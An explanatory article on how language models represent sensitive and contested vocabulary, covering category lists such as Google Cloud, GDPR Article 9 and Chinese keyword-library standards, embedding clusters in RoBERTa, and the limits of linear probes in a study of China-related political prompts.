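# How language models represent sensitive and politically contested vocabulary

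## What counts as sensitive or contested vocabulary, and how does a language model hold a word?

In research on language models, sensitive vocabulary means words that a law, a policy or a researcher marks for special care. A group of such words is called a sensitive category. In the sentence "The senator told the church that the bank had paid for the attack," "senator" is a political word, "church" religious, "bank" financial and "attack" violent. Researchers also study contested terms, which signal a side because the speaker could have used another word for the same thing. For example, an American who calls the federal tax on large inheritances the "death tax" probably opposes it, while one who says "estate tax" reveals much less about their view.

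A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a very large body of text. It stores and processes every word as a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, search those numbers for information about money, violence, politics, religion and partisanship. Safety researchers choose the same categories for their own reasons.

### Topic, offensiveness and side

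A word's topic, its offensiveness and whether it signals which side the speaker is on are separate properties, though people who talk about "sensitive words" often confuse them. "Church" has a religious topic, but it isn't offensive and doesn't signal a side, since believers and atheists both use it. The swear word "goddam" is offensive, but a driver who says it over a flat tyre isn't talking about religion, despite the word's religious origin, and listeners learn nothing about the driver's politics.

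Psychologists measure this kind of offensiveness with a taboo rating, the average score people give a word for how much of a swear word it is. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, use ratings for 1,205 English words and warn that they do not distinguish slurs from other taboo words. "Goddam", for example, scores fairly high but insults no group. A slur also still offends inside an "if" clause or a report of what somebody else said, where most words lose their force. This led Grindrod and Grindrod to suspect that a model might store the offence with the word itself.

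Some words, though, are offensive only in certain sentences. The Greek word "αδελφή" can mean "sister", "nun" or a derogatory term for a gay man. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Explain the Flag*, which describes a hate-speech detector for English, French and Greek. To build its English word list, they collected 11,310 entries that the editors of Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, had labelled derogatory, offensive or similar, and kept 3,904 as inherently derogatory toward a group. Even a good word list misses some hate speech, because a writer can, without using a slur, call for a man's arrest on the grounds that he is a Muslim and therefore a terrorist. So the detector has a second branch, in which a language model judges the whole text without consulting the list.

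"Death tax" needs a different test, which is to compare it with "estate tax". The two phrases share a topic and neither is rude. They differ only in the political side they suggest. A contested term is hard to study alone because a model that reacts to "death tax" may be reacting to taxation. Some words, such as a slur against a religious group, have a topic, give offence and show where the speaker stands, which may be part of why these properties get confused.

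### Who draws up the lists

The organisations that define sensitive categories mix these properties to suit their own needs. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for a commercial service that scores customers' text, lists sixteen categories. Toxic, Derogatory, Insult and Profanity describe offensiveness, while Finance, Politics, Religion & Belief, Health and Legal are topics. Finance covers banking, loans, credit, investing and insurance, Politics covers any discussion of public policy, and Religion & Belief includes places of worship and astrology. Violent covers scenes of violence and gore, and separate categories cover weapons, war, and death and tragedy.

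For each category, the service returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to belong to that category. The score does not measure severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may well consider the slashing worse. The senator sentence would presumably raise the scores for politics, religion, finance and violence, but few moderators would want to remove it.

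European data-protection law classifies information about people, rather than words, as sensitive. Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the processing of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The same rule covers genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data on health, sex life and sexual orientation. It would apply to a database entry revealing that a named person worships at a church, but not to the word "church" in a novel. The list does not include violence or money, although many people would sooner hide their bank balance than their religion.

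China's rules for public AI services come closest to a list of forbidden words. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, requires providers to have a "comprehensive" keyword library covering seventeen risks. Eight concern what the document calls socialist core values and include incitement to subvert state power, separatism, harm to the image of the state, terrorism, and the promotion of violence or obscenity. The other nine are forms of discrimination, including discrimination based on beliefs.

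Providers must have the library, but its size and weekly updates are only recommendations, which the text marks with the word "should". The recommended total is at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The minimum counts per risk add up to only 2,500, so even a provider that follows every recommendation chooses the subject of most of its keywords.

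The national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It repeats the numbers but moves them into an appendix "for reference", and the two administrations class the whole standard as recommended. The main text still includes keywords. Providers must filter all training data, and the standard suggests doing this with keywords, trained classifiers or human spot checks. They must also use keywords, classifiers and other means to check what users type. For models that run on the user's own device, the standard also calls for technologies such as keyword libraries to review output.

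Both Chinese documents expect a model to answer some questions on political topics. Each describes two banks of at least 500 test questions, one that a model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second bank covers subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, ethnicity and history. Under the 2024 document, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first bank and at most 5 per cent of a sample from the second. A provider therefore could not tell which bank a question belongs in by matching a keyword such as "political system".

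Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, compiled *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to keep such words out of its search suggestions. The compilers call the selection subjective, and their test was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web text used to train models such as T5, was filtered with the same list. Its developers took a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and, among other cleaning steps, removed every page that contained even one listed word.

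Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that lacked only this filter. The filter had removed under 8 per cent of the pages (reducing them from 395 million to 365 million) but about 21 per cent of the text (from 198 billion words and punctuation marks to 156 billion). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept, as expected when a single word can trigger removal.

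Many of the discarded pages were not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary and judged 16 clusters, containing 31 per cent of the pages, to be largely sexual. Other clusters held pages on science, medicine and health, or legal and political documents. The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a small sample of discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages. Several of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

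The filter also removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent in white-aligned English. These figures are estimates because a statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, but the gap is too wide for a few wrong labels to explain. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such blocklists to build web corpora.

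The lists cover the four categories of the senator sentence very unevenly:

| List | Financial | Violent | Political | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Banking, credit, insurance | Scenes of violence, gore | Political news, public policy | Faith, places of worship |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Absent | Absent | A person's opinions | A person's beliefs |
| TC260, keyword library | Absent | Promotion of violence, terrorism | Subversion, separatism, harm to the state's image | Discrimination on the basis of beliefs |
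| Shutterstock, as used for C4 | No such category | No such category | No such category | No such category |

The lists disagree because their makers wanted different things. A business may want to keep its customer-service chatbot from giving investment advice, so it needs a finance label. European legislators wanted to protect people who might be persecuted for their beliefs, and a finance label wouldn't help with that. The Chinese documents focus on what a text advocates, so they come closest to recording a political side, but only whether the text is for or against the state. None of the lists pairs "death tax" with "estate tax", so a researcher who wants contested terms has to collect them elsewhere. A claim that a model "recognises sensitive words" therefore means little unless we know which list the words came from.

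### From token to hidden state

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the senator sentence into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa-base, a small open model from 2019 that Grindrod and Grindrod examined, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. These include common words, such as "church", and fragments, such as "ologists", from which the tokeniser builds rarer words. "Church", "church" after a space and "church" without one are separate entries, and before training the model has no information that they are related.

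Each token number points to a row in a table. The row is the token's static embedding, a list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. In RoBERTa-base each row has 768 numbers, and the whole table has about 38.6 million. These numbers are not written by engineers but learned in training, which adjusts them together with the rest of the model to improve its predictions. "Bank" gets the same row in the senator sentence as in "the boat drifted towards the bank", so the row alone cannot show which kind of bank the writer meant. Grindrod and Grindrod distinguish two possibilities. The rows might already be rich in meaning, or they might do little more than identify the token, with the meaning supplied later in processing.

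That later processing turns the static embedding into a hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes for a token in its context. The model first adds numbers that encode the token's position in the sentence. It then passes the result through a series of processing steps called layers, each of which produces a new hidden state for every token. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers, which is few by current standards.

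Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. RoBERTa-base has 12 heads in each layer. To update "bank", a head computes a list of numbers from the hidden state of "bank" (the query) and another from the hidden state of every token it may look at (the keys). It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. A large total means a good match. The head converts the totals into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to average a third set of lists, the values, which hold the information to pass on. If "paid" received a weight of 0.7 and all the other tokens shared the remaining 0.3, the update to "bank" would come mostly from "paid", and that could push its hidden state towards the financial sense. (The weights here are invented, and real heads rarely have a job that neat.) After the heads, a feed-forward network transforms each token's numbers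 separately, without looking at its neighbours. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to a token's hidden state h:

new h = old h + what the heads brought in + what the feed-forward network added

RoBERTa's attention heads can attend to tokens on both sides of a word. In the models behind most chatbots, which write text from left to right, a head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. When such a model processes "bank", the only context it has is "The senator told the church that the", because "paid" comes later. A hidden state can draw on all four sensitive words only at "attack". A researcher studying how a model represents a sentence must therefore choose a token as well as a layer, and two studies of the same model can differ just because they made different choices.

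One can treat the 768 numbers of a hidden state as coordinates, so that every token in every sentence becomes a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property, such as partisanship, varies. To find how far along it a hidden state lies, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. With three dimensions instead of 768, a hidden state of (2, 1, 0) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. A second hidden state, (−1, 0.5, 3), gives −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2, which is on the other side of zero. Its large third coordinate has no effect because the direction's third number is 0.

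A simple way to find a direction is to average the hidden states from many texts with the property, average those from texts without it, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers more often use linear probes or sparse autoencoders, which learn directions from data. The direction they find usually mixes many coordinates, so a single one of the 768 numbers seldom represents religion by itself.

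A model may represent topic, offensiveness and side at different points on this path. "Church" concerns religion in nearly every sentence, so its static embedding could encode the topic before any layer has run. The offence in "αδελφή" depends on the words around it. "Death tax" has no single static embedding in a model like RoBERTa, whose tokens do not span the space between two words. The embedding table has separate rows for "death" and "tax", and people of every party use both words. If the model represents the side that the phrase signals, its layers must compute it from the combination.

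## Are financial, violent, political and religious words grouped before the model reads a sentence?

If a model groups "church" with other religious words before any layer has run, the row for "church" in its embedding table should lie closer to the row for "religion" than to the row for "revenue". Grindrod and Grindrod looked for such groupings in RoBERTa-base by sorting every row of the table into 200 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, without using the rest of the model. Several clusters have an obvious subject, such as money, religion, war or the names of politicians. Evidence from larger and newer models also suggests such grouping, but it is patchier.

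### How k-means sorts a vocabulary

A researcher first chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres in the space. The program then assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its assigned points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes cluster. Each round lowers the total squared distance between the points and their centres, so the process always ends, but different starting positions can lead to different results.

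Suppose that each word had two numbers instead of 768, with invented positions of (1, 1) for "money", (1, 2) for "revenue", (5, 5) for "church" and (6, 5) for "religion". Suppose also that k = 2, with the first centre starting on "money" and the second on "revenue". "Church" and "religion" are both slightly nearer to "revenue", so they join its cluster, and the second centre moves to the average of the three words, (4, 4). "Revenue" is now nearer to the first centre, so it switches clusters. The centres move to (1, 1.5) and (5.5, 5), nothing changes in the next round, and the program stops with the financial words in one cluster and the religious words in the other.

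The algorithm has no information about what words mean, so a person has to read each cluster and decide what its members share. It also puts each token in exactly one cluster, even if the token fits two equally well.

### The clusters in RoBERTa

The 200 clusters range in size from a single token to 1,524. Grindrod and Grindrod set aside 74 of them, most of which contain only symbols and pieces of words. Many others follow spelling or grammar, such as a cluster of verbs ending in "-ed". The researchers list 67 clusters as the clearer cases of words united by meaning, each with a label and the five tokens closest to its centre. Seven of these match the four sensitive categories well:

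| Category | Label | Five most central tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Financial terms | funding, money, investments, payments, revenue |
| Religious | Religious terms (particularly Christian) | church, religious, churches, religion, Christians |
| Religious | God and deities | God (with and without a space before it), god, Jesus, deity |
| Religious | Islam and Islamic countries | Palestin, Pakistan, Syria, Muslim, Pakistani |
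| Political | Political names | Trump, Obama, Putin, Tillerson, Clinton |
| Violent | Negative events | massacre, violence, confrontation, terrorism, harassment |
| Violent | Military and warfare | soldiers, military, firearms, weapons, troops |

Politics is the least unified of the four categories. Politicians' names form one cluster, but general political words are scattered across others. "Senator" is in a cluster of official roles with "Director" and "Manager", "politician" is with "journalist" and "lawyer", and "mayor" is with "council" and "city". Collecting the political vocabulary would require merging several clusters, which would also bring in many non-political words such as "Manager" and "lawyer".

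Spelling also separates tokens with related meanings. "Terrorism" with a space before it is in the cluster with "massacre", while "terrorism" without the space is in a cluster with "esteem", "abortion", "commerce" and "significant". Grindrod and Grindrod label the second cluster "high register terms", but all five of its central tokens lack the space, and that may explain the grouping just as well.

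### A test with cluster 172

People who judge clusters by eye can see patterns they hope to find, so the researchers added a statistical test. They used surveys in which people had rated words for pleasantness (valence), concreteness, taboo, the age at which people learn them, and iconicity, which is how closely a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "fizzle". They then tested whether each cluster's ratings differed from those expected of randomly chosen words.

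They work through the method with cluster 172, whose central words are "horrible", "bizarre", "ridiculous", "disgusting" and "terrible". Pleasantness ratings were available for 8,751 tokens, 340 of them in this cluster. The researchers rounded each rating down to a whole number, which gave eight bins. If the 340 words were a random draw, they should fall into the bins in the same proportions as the full set:

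| Pleasantness rating | All 8,751 tokens | Expected among 340 | Found in cluster 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.99 | 53 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 to 2.99 | 576 | 22 | 117 |
| 3 to 3.99 | 984 | 38 | 149 |
| 4 to 4.99 | 1,740 | 68 | 52 |
| 5 to 5.99 | 3,021 | 117 | 12 |
| 6 to 6.99 | 1,760 | 68 | 6 |
| 7 to 7.99 | 587 | 23 | 0 |
| 8 and above | 30 | 1 | 0 |

In the cluster, 270 words have a rating below 4, where random drawing would give about 63. The multinomial formula turns the whole column of counts into a probability:

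P = m! / (C₁! × C₂! × … × C₈!) × p₁^C₁ × p₂^C₂ × … × p₈^C₈

Here m is the number of words (340), C₁ to C₈ are the cluster's counts in each bin, and p₁ to p₈ are the shares of all rated tokens in each bin. For example, p₁ is 53/8,751, or about 0.006. The powers of p give the probability of drawing the words in one particular order, and the factorials count how many orders produce the same counts.

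For cluster 172, the natural logarithm of P is −354.667. A low value alone proves little, because any exact set of eight counts is unlikely. Grindrod and Grindrod drew 100,000 random sets of 340 words from the same proportions and calculated the value for each. A typical random set has a value around −19 by the same formula, and the cluster's value was far below the whole simulated range. A cluster passed the test if fewer than about 5 in 100,000 random sets would have a value as low. With 200 clusters and five properties, that threshold should produce a false pass in only about one of every twenty repetitions of the study.

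Seventy-three clusters passed for at least one property, and some passed for several: 60 for concreteness, 36 for age of learning, 27 for pleasantness, 9 for iconicity and 6 for taboo. Grindrod and Grindrod doubt the iconicity result, since word length might explain it. Still, they conclude that the static embeddings contain information about meaning as well as the token's identity, because spelling and grammar alone could hardly produce clusters as lopsided as cluster 172. That conclusion looks sound. However, the test doesn't measure topics, because none of the surveys covered how financial or religious a word is. For the four sensitive categories, the evidence from RoBERTa is the researchers' own reading of the clusters.

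### Taboo words

The taboo result is much weaker. Only 1,085 tokens had a taboo rating, and Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the six clusters that passed because each contained only one rated token. A single token should not be able to pass. Its rating bin holds at least one of the 1,085 rated tokens, so a token drawn at random from them has at least a 1 in 1,085 chance of landing in that bin, well above the cutoff of 5 in 100,000. This suggests an error in the calculation, and the paper is also inconsistent about which clusters it discounts.

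The researchers name three of the four remaining clusters, which they had labelled "medical terms", "sex, gender, and sexual terms" and "negative events". They explain the medical cluster's inclusion by pointing to words such as "cancer" and "tumour", which they think plausibly have high taboo scores. But few people would call "tumour" a swear word, and the test also responds to any unusual spread of ratings, including unusually few taboo words.

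Grindrod and Grindrod warn that a cluster can pass because of a property that only correlates with taboo. The "negative events" cluster, for example, is about massacres and harassment, regardless of its taboo scores. None of the 67 labels refers to swear words or slurs. Grindrod and Grindrod suspect that a model stores a slur's offence with the word itself, and they may still be right, but this study gives the idea little support.

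### How much the labels can bear

A label such as "financial terms" describes the words nearest the centre of a cluster. Grindrod and Grindrod assume that these words best represent the cluster, and say that they have not tested this. They do not report what share of the cluster's words are financial, or how many financial words are in other clusters.

Some clusters reflect facts about the world rather than the meanings of words. The researchers point out that knowing "Obama" names a politician is arguably knowledge about a person. Such facts go out of date. "Tillerson" is among the five most central political names because RoBERTa dates from 2019, soon after Rex Tillerson's time as US secretary of state. A model trained on this year's news would presumably have a different name in its place.

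The religious clusters are also lopsided. "Christians" is near the centre of a cluster about churches and religion, while "Muslim" is near the centre of one about Syria and Pakistan. A likely reason is that the English text used in training often mentions Muslims in news about those countries and Christians in connection with congregations. K-means then exaggerates the difference, because it cannot place "Muslim" in both clusters even if the word lies almost halfway between them. Someone who used the "religious terms" cluster to detect religion would find the Christians and miss the word "Muslim". (Whether models link Muslims with violence in the text they write is a separate question.)

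### Larger and newer models

Researchers can avoid relying on their own labels by using categories that somebody else drew up. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds, fruit and clothing, from 1970s psychology experiments. They ran k-means on the static embeddings of more than 40 models, setting k to the number of human categories. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their embeddings are not public.

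The main score, adjusted mutual information, is 0 when clusters match the human categories no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. The static embeddings averaged about 0.45, and the hidden states at each model's best layer reached about 0.55, so much of the grouping exists before any layer has run. Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 at its best layer and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. This weakens the objection that RoBERTa is old and small. But RoBERTa belongs to the BERT family, which did especially well, so the clusters in a typical chatbot model may be less tidy.

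Shani and colleagues also tested whether a word's closeness to its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", follows people's judgements of how typical it is. In the static embeddings of most models that generate text from left to right, the correlation was below 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is a reason not to treat the five central words in RoBERTa's clusters as the most typical ones, although the test measured closeness to a category name rather than to a cluster's centre.

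The newer evidence on the sensitive categories themselves is thinner. In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) studied the input embeddings of three model families, ALBERT, T5 and Llama-3, without fixing the number of clusters in advance. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and used an algorithm that finds groups whose members have more links to each other than chance would produce. They found a group of 903 words about social structures and a Christianity group with a precision of 0.818, meaning about 82 per cent of its members belonged there. "Islam", "Judaism" and "Talmud" were in a separate cluster, so Christianity was again apart from Islam, but this time Islam was grouped with Judaism instead of with countries.

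A financial cluster also appears in the output table at the end of another model, OLMoE-1B-7B. This table also has one row per token, and the model compares the rows with its last hidden state to choose the next token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) applied k-means to the table. With 1,000 clusters, they found one that they call "Economic terminology", which includes "economic", "capitalism", "capital" and "recession". With few clusters, they got mostly groups of word forms, so whether a topic appears can depend on the number of clusters the researcher chooses.

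Spelling still affects the clusters even when their number, k, is large. Peng, An and Shang (2024), in *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*, divided the output table of Llama-3-8B into 1,024 clusters. One contains positive adjectives such as "beautiful" and "excellent", but another contains "lunch", "lens", "lip", "lobby" and "laptop", which seem to share little except their first letter.

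The groupings are not unique to one model. Khatir and colleagues compared the neighbours of 20,603 tokens found in the vocabularies of both Llama-3-70B and T5-11B. On average, the two models shared 64 per cent of a token's three nearest neighbours and 47 per cent of its nearest fifty, whereas unrelated embedding tables would share almost none. The 47 per cent figure is the better guide to categories like religion, which contain far more than three words.

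### Directions instead of clusters

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) also tested larger models in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, using directions built from ten pairs of opposites each. For a kind–cruel direction, they subtracted the static embedding of "cruel" from that of "kind", did the same for nine similar pairs, scaled the differences to equal length, and averaged them. They then measured where 301 words lay along 28 directions and compared the positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

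The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in Google's Gemma-3 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, and were somewhat weaker in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with up to 72 billion. These results extend the RoBERTa finding about pleasantness to much larger models, but they don't show that financial or religious words form groups. The researchers dropped the survey's liberal–conservative scale, the scale closest to measuring political side, because the ratings varied too much for reliable estimates.

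Kozlowski and colleagues also showed that a word's embedding affects the model's answers even after all the layers have run, which clustering alone cannot establish. They shifted a word's embedding along one direction by 35 per cent of the embedding's length, then asked the model about the word. Shifting "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, could make the model more likely to call winter kind. Such side effects were larger when the two directions were more closely aligned, and averaged about 10 percentage points for the most aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model.

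In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) gave Llama models prompts such as "Tell me about army" and took the hidden states from a layer 30 to 50 per cent of the way through the model. Positions along 32 directions again correlated with human ratings, at just over 0.3 to above 0.8. The model has already read a prompt by that point, so the result shows only that this kind of structure is present in the middle layers too.

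Together, these studies make it likely that the static embeddings of larger models also group words by subject, but none of them tests a recent large model against independent word lists for all four sensitive categories. The reported clusters cover economics and Christianity better than violence, and political vocabulary was scattered even in RoBERTa.

A word's cluster would in any case reveal little about which side a speaker is on. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), which sorts the whole-word tokens of several models into 40 clusters, notes that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often share a cluster because they share a subject. RoBERTa's 200 clusters separate "horrible" from "incredible" but group "sadness" with "excitement". Two rival words for the same policy would probably share a cluster too.

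## How do probes and sparse autoencoders detect a category, and what does a high score prove?

Researchers often train a linear probe to look for one particular property, whereas k-means groups words by overall closeness. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state. It needs labelled examples, so it can find only categories that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a few active features out of thousands. It needs no labels and can find categories that nobody was looking for. Both methods can produce high scores from very weak evidence.

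### From hidden states to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents religion. She runs 200 sentences through it, half of them about religion, and saves the hidden state of each sentence's last token at one layer. In a left-to-right model, only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole sentence. She labels the sentences about religion +1 and the rest −1.

The probe is a list of weights, w, with one weight for each number in a hidden state. It scores a sentence with the same calculation that measures how far a hidden state lies along a direction. A positive total counts as religious and a negative one as not religious. (Most probes also add a constant to the total, which the formulas here leave out.)

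Ridge regression, a common way to fit the weights, looks for the w that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of sentence i and yᵢ is its label. The first part grows when scores miss their labels. The second part grows with the size of the weights, and the researcher chooses the number λ to set how much that matters. One formula gives the answer directly:

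w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table with one hidden state per row, y is the list of labels, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In an invented example, four sentences are each represented by two numbers. The religious sentences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the others are (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). XᵀX then has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Xᵀy is (8, 0). With λ = 1, the weights are 8/17 and 0/5, or about 0.47 and 0. The second weight is zero because the second number is 1 as often in religious sentences as in the others. A new sentence at (1, 3) scores 0.47 and is classified as religious.

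Finally, the researcher tests the probe on sentences she did not use to fit it, because without this test the score can be worthless.

### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

A probe with enough weights can fit any labels. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three points by label, however two labels are assigned, as long as the points don't lie in a row. It can fail with four points, for example when each pair of opposite corners of a square has its own label. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can separate up to 4,097 points under any such labeling, barring exact alignments.

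A perfect fit requires w · hᵢ = yᵢ for every prompt, so 48 prompts give 48 equations with 4,096 unknown weights. Because there are more unknowns than equations, some set of weights will normally fit any of the roughly 32 trillion ways to split the prompts evenly between two labels.

Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) shows how easily this can mislead a study of political content. Frank wrote 24 prompts on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive (Tiananmen Square, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the party, Hong Kong, and Covid) and paired each with a control prompt on a subject unconnected with the party. He fitted ridge probes with λ = 1 to the last token's hidden state at a range of layers, and scored them on the same 48 prompts. The probes were 100 per cent accurate at every layer he tried in all nine models, which came from five developers including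 Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft.

Frank then ran null controls, which repeat a probe on an irrelevant distinction or on shuffled labels to show how high it can score without detecting the category of interest. In Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, probes also separated food from technology, science from history, and geography from music with 100 per cent accuracy at all twelve layers. These sets had only 16 prompts each, which made them even easier to split. When Frank randomly shuffled the labels of the political set 200 times, the probes still reached 100 per cent from the third layer onward. The perfect political score was therefore not evidence that the models treat political content differently from other content.

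Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced such controls in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They had plenty of data, almost 40,000 training sentences, but worried that a probe might memorise words. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. "Church" might always be tagged as an adverb, for example, and "paid" as a plural noun. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

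A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 26 points, the probe's selectivity. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the random one, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The extra flexibility barely improved accuracy on the real task but let the probe memorise many more of the random labels. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a lot.

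Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than the one on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can read a word's identity more easily from the first layer and use it as a shortcut.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that the random tags in control tasks create a task unlike any real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words. The objection is fair, because a control task measures how much a probe can memorise and is a poor measure of how hard the real task is.

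### Testing on a topic the probe has not seen

The held-out category test checks whether a probe has only memorised its examples. The researcher trains the probe on some topics and tests it on a topic absent from the training set, where a probe that has only memorised will fail.

Frank trained probes on five of his six Chinese topics and their controls, tested them on the sixth, and repeated this until he had tested on every topic. At each model's best layer, the probes' average accuracy over the six topics was 100 per cent in three of the eight models he reports and between 93.8 and 99.0 per cent in the other five.

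In a different test, Frank divided the prompts into six groups with a balanced mix of labels, instead of one group per topic. Shuffled labels scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, while the true labels scored between 73 and 100 per cent. The 50 per cent should be compared with this wider range. Oddly, the true labels did worse in this test, even though the probe had probably been trained on every topic. A different choice of layers may explain this.

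The groups in the held-out category test are tiny, and the paper gives their sizes inconsistently. It lists eight prompts for Tiananmen, four each for Tibet, Xinjiang and Xi Jinping, and two each for Hong Kong and Covid, which adds up to 24 instead of 48. The scores fit groups twice as large. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 88 per cent on Xinjiang, which is possible with eight prompts (seven right) but not with four.

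If the groups were twice the listed size, Qwen3-8B missed one prompt out of 48, GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, missed four, and DeepSeek's model missed three or four. Frank argues that a perfect score cannot be an artefact of the small sample because some models fell short of it, but they fell short by only a few prompts. He also credits reasoning training for the perfect score of GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, which beat GLM-4-9B by only those four prompts.

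Frank estimated the uncertainty in his results by repeatedly drawing random samples of prompts from them, and found no uncertainty for the three models with perfect scores. This method could not have shown any, because those models' results contained no mistakes to draw. A probe with a true error rate of 6 per cent would get all 48 prompts right about one time in twenty, if the prompts were independent.

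Frank's method of choosing layers raises the scores further. He tried about a dozen layers per model and reported the best one after seeing the test results. To check the effect, he averaged the scores of all the layers between 40 and 75 per cent of the way through each model. In six of the eight models, the average was within 6 points of the best layer's score. In GLM-4, the best layer scored 94.8 per cent and the average was 78.8 per cent. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the best layer scored 99.0 per cent and the average was 83.3 per cent.

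Even so, the probes did far better than chance on new topics, averaging 79 per cent or more across the middle layers. That would be hard to achieve with memorised labels. The probes had detected something that the six Chinese topics share and the controls lack.

### Political sensitivity, or just China?

Frank's test doesn't establish his conclusion that the models encode a general concept of "politically sensitive", because every sensitive prompt concerned China and the controls did not. A probe trained on Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong could classify Tiananmen as another Chinese subject and score 100 per cent without any information about sensitivity. A probe trained on shuffled labels would fail whether the original probe had detected sensitivity or China, since shuffled labels follow neither.

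The same gap affects selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of AI models, says high selectivity indicates that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property. This goes too far, because a comparison with random labels can reveal that a probe memorises, but not that it reads a different, equally real property that happens to correlate with the label.

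Some of Frank's results suggest that the probes detect more than whether a text is about China. In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), he reports that the same keyword gets different scores at layer 16 of Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt frames it. A probe that responded only to the word "Tiananmen" would give the same score each time. But framing may also change how far a sentence is about China, so this evidence is weak. In the first study, probes on Qwen3-8B recognised Tiananmen and Covid perfectly by layer 3, while Tibet stayed at 62.5 per cent in layers 6 to 9 and reached 87.5 per cent by layer 12. Frank reads this as a sign that some sensitive topics have more distinctive language than others, but the topics recognised earlier might equally be more recognisably Chinese.

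A better test would include harmless questions about China, such as how to fold dumplings or how fast the train from Beijing to Shanghai runs. If a probe trained on Frank's prompts flagged these as sensitive, it would be detecting the topic of China rather than sensitivity. His conclusion would be much stronger if the probe classified them as harmless and still flagged questions about Tiananmen.

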